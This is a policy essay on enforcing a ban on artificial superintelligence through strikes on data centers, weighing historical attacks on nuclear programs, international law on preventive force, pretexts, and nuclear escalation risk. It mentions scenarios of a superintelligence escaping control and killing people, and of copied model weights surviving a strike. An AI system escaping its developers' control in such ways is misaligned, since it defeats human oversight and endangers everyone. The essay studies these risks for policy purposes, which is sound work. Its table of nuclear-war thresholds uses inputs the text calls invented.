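A few drones put some of the world's best-funded data centers out of service for months, even though Amazon was under no embargo. However, Amazon was making repairs in a war zone, and a commercial provider has to restore far more than a training run needs. A government in a hurry might move the surviving chips to another site. Many of Amazon's customers similarly moved their software. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that also went down, reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and several payment services had recovered after moving to Amazon data centers in Europe,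 the United States or Asia.

### The dispute over Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Politicians have often cited the raid as proof that bombing works. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that Israel's strike on the Osiraq reactor substantially delayed Iraq's nuclear program. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Iraqi scientists expected it to produce about 2 kilograms a year, the CIA expected about 1, and Israel expected 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken two and a half years at the Iraqi rate and five at the CIA's. Diverting that much would have required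 moving radioactive uranium rods some 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could have cut off the fuel in response.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their facilities, hide sources of heat, and design walls that would blow out and leave a building's frame standing.

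Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, points out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Without the reactor, it had to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved very difficult. Reiter replies that inspectors would have stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb anyway. He adds that nobody was watching the enrichment program, which might have produced enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

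Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that both sides were partly right about the attack on the Osirak reactor. The attack set off a new covert weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path. By 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon despite gross inefficiency. Reiter disagrees with her about Saddam's earlier intentions, writing that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979.

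A ban's supporters would welcome a ten-year delay in an AI project, even if the strike left the government more determined. But in Iraq, it was the 1991 Gulf War that stopped the nuclear program, and inspectors then found and dismantled what remained. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had destroyed a site that foreigners visited regularly. If a coalition bombed a declared data center that was open to inspectors, the host might rebuild somewhere they could not go.

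### Other attacks on nuclear programs

Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed, or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to having a bomb, when attacks are hardest to justify.

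Sixteen cases are too few to support fine distinctions, but some of the conditions for success carry over to AI. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain that Israel could destroy reactors in Iraq and, in 2007, Syria because each country had concentrated its facilities in one place. Iraq also depended on France, which refused to help again after the raid. A country that trains AI at one large site with imported chips is in a similar position. China is more like Iran, which had many sites and its own engineers.

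The Norwegian heavy water plant at Vemork is perhaps the closest parallel to a chip factory, because Germany's wartime nuclear project had no other source of heavy water. Even so, the Allies had to attack the supply three times. Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant's equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it running again within months. American bombers hit the plant in November. The Germans then tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

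States sometimes accept large risks to attack nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers strikes that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out, finds that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation reliably deters attackers. It also finds that states are more likely to strike if they expect the other side to use its weapons. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would presumably have an even stronger reason to strike data centers.

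### Desert Fox

In December 1998, after UN inspectors reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox. They attacked about 100 targets, including missile factories, air defenses and the buildings of Saddam Hussein's security services. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iraq's missile program by a year or two.

The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years, during which foreign governments had little reliable information about its weapons. The search after the 2003 invasion showed that there had been little left for bombs to destroy. But David Kay, who first led that search, came to think the strikes had discouraged Iraqi weapons work more than people realized at the time.

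Four days of bombing slightly delayed missile work but deprived governments of their best evidence about everything else. Anyone enforcing an AI ban would face the same tradeoff wherever inspectors still had some access.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. Early damage reports conflicted. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* describes a leaked American assessment that the strikes had set Iran back "maybe a few months", and claims by unnamed officials that the centrifuges were largely intact. By September 2025, however, an analysis based on IAEA findings had concluded that the attacks knocked out nearly all the centrifuges at the three sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank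 says* (2025).

Even so, the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb grew by only about half a year. According to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), American agencies thought before the strikes that Iran could build one in three to six months, and afterwards that it could do so in nine to twelve. That estimate had not changed two months into the war that began in February 2026.

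One reason is that the second campaign had other priorities. American attacks focused on conventional forces. According to a satellite analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post, the nuclear-related strikes mainly hit weapons development sites and did little new damage to the enrichment plants.

The surviving uranium matters more because Iran's 440 kilograms had already gone through most of the enrichment work. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* describes it as stored in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Copied model weights would be the AI equivalent, since they preserve the result of months of computation after the machines are destroyed, and they would be much easier to hide than uranium.

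Other experts see a longer delay. In June 2026, the Israeli analyst Ron Ben-Yishai put it at three to five years (*What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, 2026). In Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), Albright calls the campaign "very successful" from a technical point of view and considers the old centrifuge program gone. But James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, still thought in August that Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year. These judgments differ partly because rebuilding an industry takes much longer than making one weapon from what is left. For a ban on superintelligence, the shorter time would be the relevant one, because a single success could defeat the ban.

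Associated Press' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026) reports that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed plants since June 2025. The strikes and the threat of more may have deterred Iran. But IAEA inspectors still have not returned to the damaged sites.

IAEA inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

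### Burying or scattering the chips

Attacks give a state good reason to build underground. Iran is building a tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. The United States and Israel believe that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain, according to *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026). *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has been testing munitions that may reach deeper than the bombs it used in 2025.

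A frontier data center would be harder to bury than a centrifuge hall. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building one underground takes three to five times as long as building it on the surface, adding several years, and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Enlarging it later would be extremely difficult. The site would also need large cooling outlets and power lines that reach the surface, which attackers could hit without breaking into the underground facility. At Fordow, debris still blocked all four tunnel entrances in mid-May 2026, almost a year after the American strike.

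Scattering chips across many sites is a cheaper defense. Suppose a defector spreads 100,000 chips over 100 ordinary buildings. An attacker who found and destroyed 90 of the buildings would leave 10,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months if the remaining sites could work together efficiently. In practice the run would take longer, because links between distant sites are slower than cables inside one building. Even if scattering made the project easier to detect, intelligence agencies would have to find nearly all the sites before the first attack, because the defector would then move the surviving chips.

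Braut-Hegghammer warns in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that strikes can drive a nuclear program underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. She expects a state with an early program to be the most likely to give up after an attack, because rebuilding would require so much relative to what it has. A state with advanced skills recovers faster and may decide that it needs nuclear weapons to prevent another attack. Supporters of strikes on AI projects can answer that a buried or scattered project is slower and more expensive, and that the delay is useful if others use it to tighten the embargo and negotiate. Braut-Hegghammer also thinks strikes need follow-up, and recommends offering the target incentives and addressing its security concerns.

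### Civilians and shared services

The attacks in the Gulf interrupted banking, payments, food delivery and business software. One Abu Dhabi bank's app and call center stayed down after other companies had recovered. The US military also used AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, so the same company was serving both military and civilian customers.

Attackers could reduce the harm by striking at night, when few staff are on site, or by warning the operator first. But even half an hour's warning could give the operator time to copy a model elsewhere. A treaty would reduce the harm more if it kept hospitals and banks off the clusters allowed for large training runs.

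Cutting the power to a data center by attacking the grid would also harm anyone else on that grid. In 1991 coalition bombing knocked out most of Iraq's electricity, and water and sewage plants failed as a result. If a transformer serves only the data center, hitting that transformer would be safer.

The worst damage from a strike may come from the target's retaliation. After the attacks of February 2026, Iran, without nuclear weapons, choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Arab News reports that this blocked about 20% of the world's oil supply and set off a global energy crisis. A government considering a strike would have to weigh the risk of similar harm against a delay that might last only months.

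### Striking too late, or making a state hurry

A strike on a data center cannot destroy a finished model if its owner has already stored copies elsewhere. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaties let people keep undeclared, have 1,280 gigabytes, so the model would fit. A single copy running on so few chips would be slow and might not be dangerous, but a superintelligence could perhaps obtain more computers.

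A late strike could still help if the copied model were not yet superintelligent, because its owner would need many more chips to improve it or to run many copies of it. The closer the model was to superintelligence, the less bombing would achieve.

Expecting an attack could also make a state hurry. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash program to make one bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel before the coalition could stop it. An AI developer in a similar position could save time by skipping safety tests. If others had a 10% chance each month of stopping a nine-month project, it would have a 39% chance of finishing. Cutting three months of testing would raise that chance to 53%, but would also make the project more likely to go wrong.

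A coalition could weaken this incentive by acting before training begins, for instance when a state gathers undeclared chips or starts building a large unmonitored site. Under an embargo, a defector can do little to speed up that stage. But a government that bombed a half-built data center would have to justify attacking a country that had not yet trained anything.

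## Whether international law permits a strike

A government that bombed a foreign data center would have to justify the attack under the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another, and the Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A foreign operation is also legal if the state where it takes place has agreed to it.

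*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) explains that a state that uses force bears the burden of proof and must report its reasons to the Security Council. The ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside, even by treaty. When a state commits aggression, all others have a duty not to assist it.

### Self-defense before an attack

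Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it may use force in self-defense. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, as summarized by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions. The strictest allows a state to respond only to an attack that has already occurred. The second also allows anticipatory self-defense, or pre-emption, against an imminent attack. The most permissive allows preventive self-defense against a threat that a state merely expects in the future. Milanovic writes that most international lawyers consider prevention "legally untenable".

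The classic test of imminence comes from the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces burned it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show an instant and overwhelming need for self-defense, with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. The force must also be proportionate to the threat.

Under a newer reading, a state may strike first if it has reached its last chance to defend itself. Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer who proposed a version of this test in 2003, applies it to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The enemy must be able to attack and have committed itself to attacking, and the defender must be about to lose its last opportunity to stop the attack. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive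 and therefore illegal without the Security Council's approval. Schmitt would give a state more leeway when a mistake could mean its destruction. He points out that in 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) declined to rule out even the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose survival was at stake.

### Is building ASI an armed attack?

A coalition that wanted to bomb the site of a huge training run in a state that never joined the ban would need to identify the armed attack it was trying to stop. Acquiring a dangerous technology is not normally an armed attack. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state's weapons are limited only by rules the state has accepted.

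Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, based on a 2024 book chapter, found China's AI development "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defense. But they were writing about ordinary competition in AI, not a machine that might kill everyone. The coalition could argue that what the ASI would do once built was itself the armed attack. It would then have to show that this attack was imminent and that the builder was responsible for it.

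### Imminence without a date

An ASI project would probably not qualify as an imminent threat under Webster's test until the system was about to act, when bombing might no longer help. The last-chance test fits better, because a strike can no longer eliminate a finished model once a state has copied its weights. But this test is hard to apply, because nobody knows which training run will produce ASI.

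Suppose a project plans ten training runs, and each has a 5% chance of producing ASI if the earlier ones have not. A coalition that lets all ten go ahead accepts about a 40% chance of ASI. Yet before each run, the coalition has a 95% chance of being able to wait safely for the next one. It could therefore claim before every run that this might be its last chance, and the test would no longer help it decide when to act.

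In a 1997 judgment on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that even a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. This reasoning would support a strike if governments agreed that ASI meant near-certain death, but not if they put the risk at 5%. But the court was discussing when necessity excuses breaking a treaty, and that excuse does not cover breaches of peremptory norms such as the ban on aggression.

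In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) would loosen the imminence requirement and let AI systems authorize force against grave threats that do not meet it. They call this position highly provocative.

The last-chance test also requires evidence that the enemy has committed to attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to call a rival's sole access to ASI an imminent threat, but this fear is about what the rival could do. A government that wants ASI for medicine or economic growth may have no intention of attacking anyone.

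### Harm that the builder does not intend

If an ASI escaped and killed people abroad, the state that built it could say that it never meant to use force. Most writers on the subject think a violation of Article 2(4) requires intent. But Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a state is responsible for the force it causes whether it meant to or not. One of his examples is the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not".

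Buchan also points to recent statements on cyberattacks in which Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected. By that standard, a ban could strengthen the case against a defector, because the parties would have publicly warned it that ASI might escape control.

His argument, however, concerns states that use AI systems in operations against or within other states, whereas an ASI might escape from a domestic laboratory. The ICJ also requires more for an armed attack than for other uses of force. In a 2003 case about Iranian oil platforms, it considered whether Iran had aimed its attacks specifically at the United States. A state could therefore be liable for an AI disaster even if other states had no legal right to bomb that state to prevent it.

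### The case for a strike and the case against it

The best legal argument for a strike is that the right of self-defense would be worthless if a state could use it only when it was too late. The US State Department made this argument about nuclear missiles in an April 2026 memorandum, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The department argued that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by a hostile state may come before that state has a weapon. It also considered it relevant how destructive the weapon is and whether there will be other opportunities to act. An ASI that could kill everyone would be at least as destructive as a nuclear missile.

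Supporters can also cite *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states to act on severe AI risks without conclusive evidence of how likely they are.

Opponents can reply that precaution obliges states to regulate and cooperate, but does not permit them to bomb. The American argument also assumes an openly hostile state that is building a weapon, and an ASI project may involve neither. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, warns that self-defense against attacks that might come at some unknown date would be almost the same as preventive war. A government could use the same reasoning to justify striking a rival's biology laboratories or missile research.

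Under current law, a strike on a superintelligence project in a non-party state would probably be illegal unless the Security Council authorized it.

The lower steps of the escalation ladder are easier to justify legally. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a project's training data would rarely count as force, though it might still be unlawful interference in another country's affairs. Destroying chips is more likely to count as force. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it broke machines, although no state has said so officially.

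### What the draft treaties can change

Both drafts rely on Article 51, but they also ask parties to accept Protective Actions in advance. The legal effect depends on the target.

| Target | Possible legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A party to the ban | Its consent to the treaty | It may withdraw consent or call the strike disproportionate |
| A state that has withdrawn or never joined | Self-defense | The absence of an imminent armed attack |
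| Any state, with Security Council approval | Chapter VII of the Charter | The veto |

States have given this kind of advance consent before. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only after its assembly decides to. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to take action to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and Turkish troops remain there. Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included military force.

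A party facing a strike would probably announce that it no longer consented. The coalition could answer that withdrawal takes 12 months under the treaty. Some lawyers would reply that consent to foreign force has to exist at the time of the attack.

The treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other agreement. A party that thought a planned strike was aggression could therefore cite the Charter and refuse to lend its air bases, despite its promise not to impede action against outsiders.

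Article 53 of the Vienna Convention poses a more serious problem for the drafters because it voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm. Under Article 44, a court cannot save the rest of such a treaty by removing the offending clause. If Article XII of the draft gave parties a new right to attack outsiders, the whole treaty could be void, including its inspections and chip limits. A court could avoid this by reading Article XII as allowing only what Article 51 of the UN Charter already allows. The treaty would then survive but give the parties no additional right to strike a non-party.

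The notes on precedent in the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website list Stuxnet, Operation Desert Fox and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons program, but they don't show that the law permits it. Gill explains that neither silence nor expressions of understanding create a new legal rule, and that a new exception to the ban on force would need the support of almost every state.

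A ban that nearly every state had joined could come close to that. The Vienna Convention lets lawyers interpret a treaty in light of its members' later agreements and practice, so broad support for Article XII could gradually change the accepted meaning of Article 51. A ban between the United States, China and a few allies would do much less to change it.

### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council can authorize force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter against anything it judges to be a threat to the peace, including an ASI project in a state that rejected the ban. It does not have to wait for an armed attack. Its authorization would be the most secure legal basis for a strike, but requires nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

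In 2004, a UN panel gave the standard answer to advocates of preventive force, in a passage that Iranians.global attributes to Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general. The panel said they should take any good arguments and evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refuses, there will by definition be time for negotiation and deterrence, because the threat is not imminent. It is doubtful that this time would exist with ASI, since a threat may not legally count as imminent even when the last chance to stop it is only days away.

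The Security Council veto would protect the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, and any ally they chose to shield. After American forces raided Caracas in January 2026, the Council met but nobody proposed a resolution, international lawyer Davit Khachatryan notes in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. When the Council is deadlocked, the General Assembly can condemn an attack or recommend collective action, but it cannot give binding orders. The veto-free council in the draft by Yudkowsky and Soares could not authorize force on the Security Council's behalf.

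When the ban took effect, before any crisis, the Security Council could declare large unauthorized training runs a threat to the peace and authorize specified responses. A permanent member could not later block enforcement by vetoing a new resolution, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. But all five permanent members would have to accept this at the start, and each would give up the protection of its veto for itself and its friends.

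### How states and lawyers judged earlier strikes

Sonn's *Crossing Your Neighbor's Rubicon* recounts that Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and afterward said the plant had posed a "mortal danger" to its existence. Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it in Resolution 487. The resolution did not mention that the Israeli jets had also crossed Jordan and Saudi Arabia without permission.

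States were more divided over Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. According to Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned it, while the United States, France and Germany affirmed Israel's right to self-defense. The Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, who wrote the article, agreed that preventive self-defense is unlawful. They thought Israel could better argue that the two countries were already at war and that the strikes escalated an existing conflict.

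Other lawyers disagreed. Milanovic called Israel's attack on Iran "almost certainly illegal", while Schmitt thought either side could be plausibly argued. An article in Völkerrechtsblog found no concrete evidence that Iran's leaders had committed themselves to a nuclear attack, so Israel failed even the last-chance test. But the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defended the strikes as a lawful response to an imminent attack. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) judged that the American strikes that followed were also illegal, because Iran had not attacked the United States and Israel had no valid claim of self-defense for it to join.

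In its memorandum on the war that began in February 2026, the State Department argued that the United States was continuing an armed conflict with Iran that had never ended. It did not rely on an imminent attack. Just Security published a reply calling this argument a red herring, because the United States had still not shown that Iran had committed an armed attack against the United States or Israel. Cohen and Shany, whom D'Alessandra quotes, found Israel's case harder to make than in 2025, since there had been a ceasefire and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program.

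A coalition enforcing an AI ban could face the same problem. If its first strike delayed a project by a year, it would struggle to argue soon afterwards that a second strike was also its last chance to act. It usually could not justify a strike as part of an existing war either, because most defectors would not have been fighting it. Iran had threatened Israel for decades and fired missiles at it in 2024, and many lawyers still rejected the legal case for attacking Iran.

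Governments were less critical of the strikes than lawyers were. Khachatryan criticizes Britain, France and Germany for calling on Iran to negotiate in 2026 while avoiding saying whether the strikes were lawful, and Australia's prime minister for supporting the strikes. A state with powerful allies might therefore bomb a data center illegally and face few consequences.

### The risk of a pretext

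A government could use the danger of ASI as an excuse to destroy a rival's most valuable computers. Russia used a similar pretext in 2022, when it falsely claimed that it was invading Ukraine to stop a genocide. A government could also be sincere and wrong, as the United States was about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

The draft treaties' presumption about intent makes it easier to use a violation as a pretext for a strike, because it covers even ordinary commercial models trained without permission. A rival could, for commercial or military reasons, bomb a data center training such a model and truthfully report a violation.

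The drafters reply that governments might strike anyway, and that the written limits, public statement and later review in Article XII at least make abuse harder.

The public statement could be a useful safeguard, because a government that had to commit to one purpose at the start would find it harder to switch later. D'Alessandra describes how American officials justified the 2026 war at different times as protection for Iranian protesters, regime change and self-defense. But Article XII lets the attacker delay the statement for security reasons, and the review comes only after the strike.

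Khachatryan cites the legal principle that no one should judge their own case, which Article XII does not satisfy. Britain's 2018 legal position on using force to relieve suffering in Syria was stricter. It required convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community as a whole, of extreme distress. An AI treaty could require independent experts to confirm the evidence before any bombing, while letting a party carry out reversible sabotage on its own authority. This would reduce the risk of a state bombing on a pretext, but a defector could copy its model during the delay.

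### Whether law matters when survival is at stake

Skeptics doubt that international law can prevent extinction. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, told a meeting of lawyers in 1963 that the survival of states is not a matter of law. He was defending the US naval quarantine of Cuba during the missile crisis. The argument seems even stronger for superintelligence, because a government that expects it to kill everyone will not fear a court judgment. Powerful states can also often ignore such judgments. When the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in the Nicaragua case, the United States vetoed enforcement.

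After the 2026 strikes on Iran, an article in Just Security discussed a possible "right to self-preservation", under which the law could not stop a state from protecting itself against an existential threat. A defector could claim this right too. If it believed a rival was secretly building ASI, it could say it had to build its own first, or retaliate against a strike.

Law alone probably would not restrain a terrified great power, as the skeptics argue. But a ban on ASI is itself international law, and it works only if states trust one another's promises. If the enforcers ignored the UN Charter whenever they felt threatened, other governments would have less reason to put their AI chips where those enforcers could destroy them.

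Legality can also affect how much help an attacker gets. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, after the country's president objected that the war lacked UN approval. The United States invaded anyway, but without a northern front. A coalition that needed foreign bases to reach a data center might lose them for the same reason.

Even a treaty that eventually fails can delay what it prohibits. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though technical difficulties and diplomacy also slowed it down. Under a ban on ASI, a similar delay would help only if other states used it to stop the project or to learn how to make ASI safe.

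Someone could accept these legal limits and still want a government to break them if it had only one night left to act. Gill notes that states have sometimes tolerated force without a clear legal basis, such as the quarantine of Cuba and NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. He says that negotiation had almost no chance of succeeding in those cases and that the force did not go beyond what the emergency required. Other states might also tolerate a narrow strike on an ASI project if the coalition had already tried to negotiate and could show them its evidence.

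## When the defector is the United States, China or another nuclear power

The states most able to build ASI are also the hardest to restrain. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. Both can veto action by the UN Security Council. In MIRI's version of the treaty, either could also block a finding against itself, because the treaty's council acts by consensus. They can respond to sanctions with their own export bans, and they can respond to a strike on their data centers with nuclear weapons. In 2025 the United States had a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads and China had about 600.

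Seven other states have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They would find it much harder to build ASI because they depend on foreign chips, so export controls might be enough if suppliers imposed them early. If one of these states obtained the chips anyway, the enforcers would again have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Who defects also determines who is left to enforce the ban. If only the United States or only China defected, the other could lead a coalition against it. If both defected, enforcement would fall to countries weaker than either. That is close to the present situation, in which both are developing more capable AI and neither supports a ban.

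### How North Korea avoided attack

North Korea was dangerous to attack long before it had a nuclear arsenal. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor complex, where North Korea had just unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, the secretary of defense, was confident that a strike would destroy the site but feared it would start a war. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, which is about 50 kilometers from the border. American commanders had estimated that the first three months of a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, not counting civilians. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the talks that followed produced a deal that froze the plutonium program.

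North Korea now has both kinds of deterrent. In 2017 it tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" that August, and his officials discussed a limited strike, but he met Kim Jong Un the following June. Outside experts estimate that North Korea has about 50 nuclear warheads. Iran had none, and Israel and the United States bombed it in both 2025 and 2026. Iran had relied partly on the Lebanese militia Hezbollah to deter an attack, but Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024.

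North Korea needed its artillery to deter attacks on its nuclear program until it had a nuclear deterrent. The United States and China would already have nuclear arsenals when they started an ASI project, so enforcers would have no early period in which a strike was relatively safe.

A large country can be too dangerous to attack even without nuclear weapons. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Soviet leaders about joint action against China's nuclear program, but they were not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

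Nuclear weapons do not deter every conventional attack, however. India and Pakistan bombed each other for four days in May 2025, and the next month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither led to a nuclear response. But a strike on a superpower's AI program might threaten something its leaders expect to decide the future balance of power, which these attacks did not. An attacker would also have to get past Chinese or American air defenses, and the victim could mistake the operation for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but nobody knows whether it would keep that promise if its territory were bombed.

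### Yudkowsky's argument in TIME

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023, responded to an open letter that had just asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that governments should be ready to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

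Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone, whereas some people would survive a nuclear war. He concludes that governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a war between states, and should say so openly. He later explained that he meant conventional attacks, not a nuclear first strike, and that enforcers should be willing to carry them out even if the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

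*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* provoked strong criticism, and someone raised it at a White House press briefing. One reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit in advance to strikes that could target nuclear powers. The reader saw this as a reason to take warnings against naive utilitarianism seriously. A naive utilitarian adds up expected lives and acts on the total, even when that means doing something most people would consider monstrous and the numbers could easily be wrong.

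Yudkowsky and Soares now express the idea more cautiously. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they still accept that a strike could lead to war, but they do not mention a nuclear exchange. Their example is an alliance of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which they think even a leader who disagreed would hesitate to challenge. That is plausible for most countries, but the example puts the two countries most likely to build ASI on the enforcers' side. MIRI's summary of the revised treaty describes "narrow, targeted" cyber and military operations if other methods fail. A small operation might carry less risk of escalation, but that would depend on how the target chose to respond.

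### Comparing the two risks

Yudkowsky's argument can be written as a comparison of expected deaths. Let e be the chance that ASI kills everyone once someone builds it, a the chance that the project succeeds if nobody bombs it, and s the chance that a strike prevents that success. A strike also has a chance q of causing a nuclear war. If ASI would kill X people and the war N, a strike saves more lives than it costs on average when q is below

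q* = s × a × e × X / N

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, mostly through famine, and that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion. In the table, N is 2 billion and X is 8 billion. The other inputs are invented.

| ASI kills everyone (e) | Project succeeds if not bombed (a) | Strike prevents success (s) | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war (q*) |
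|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.2% |

Being nearly certain that ASI would kill everyone is therefore not enough to justify a strike. If the project has only a 5% chance of success and bombing would probably fail to stop it, someone with Yudkowsky's view of the danger should not accept even a 2% risk of nuclear war. If the war would kill 5 billion people, every figure in the last column falls by 60%.

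Experts disagree about e by more than a factor of ten. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year. MIRI's team argues that even 10% is unacceptable. A 10% risk is a strong reason for a country to voluntarily stop building ASI, but it does not by itself show that bombing another country's project is worth the risk of nuclear war.

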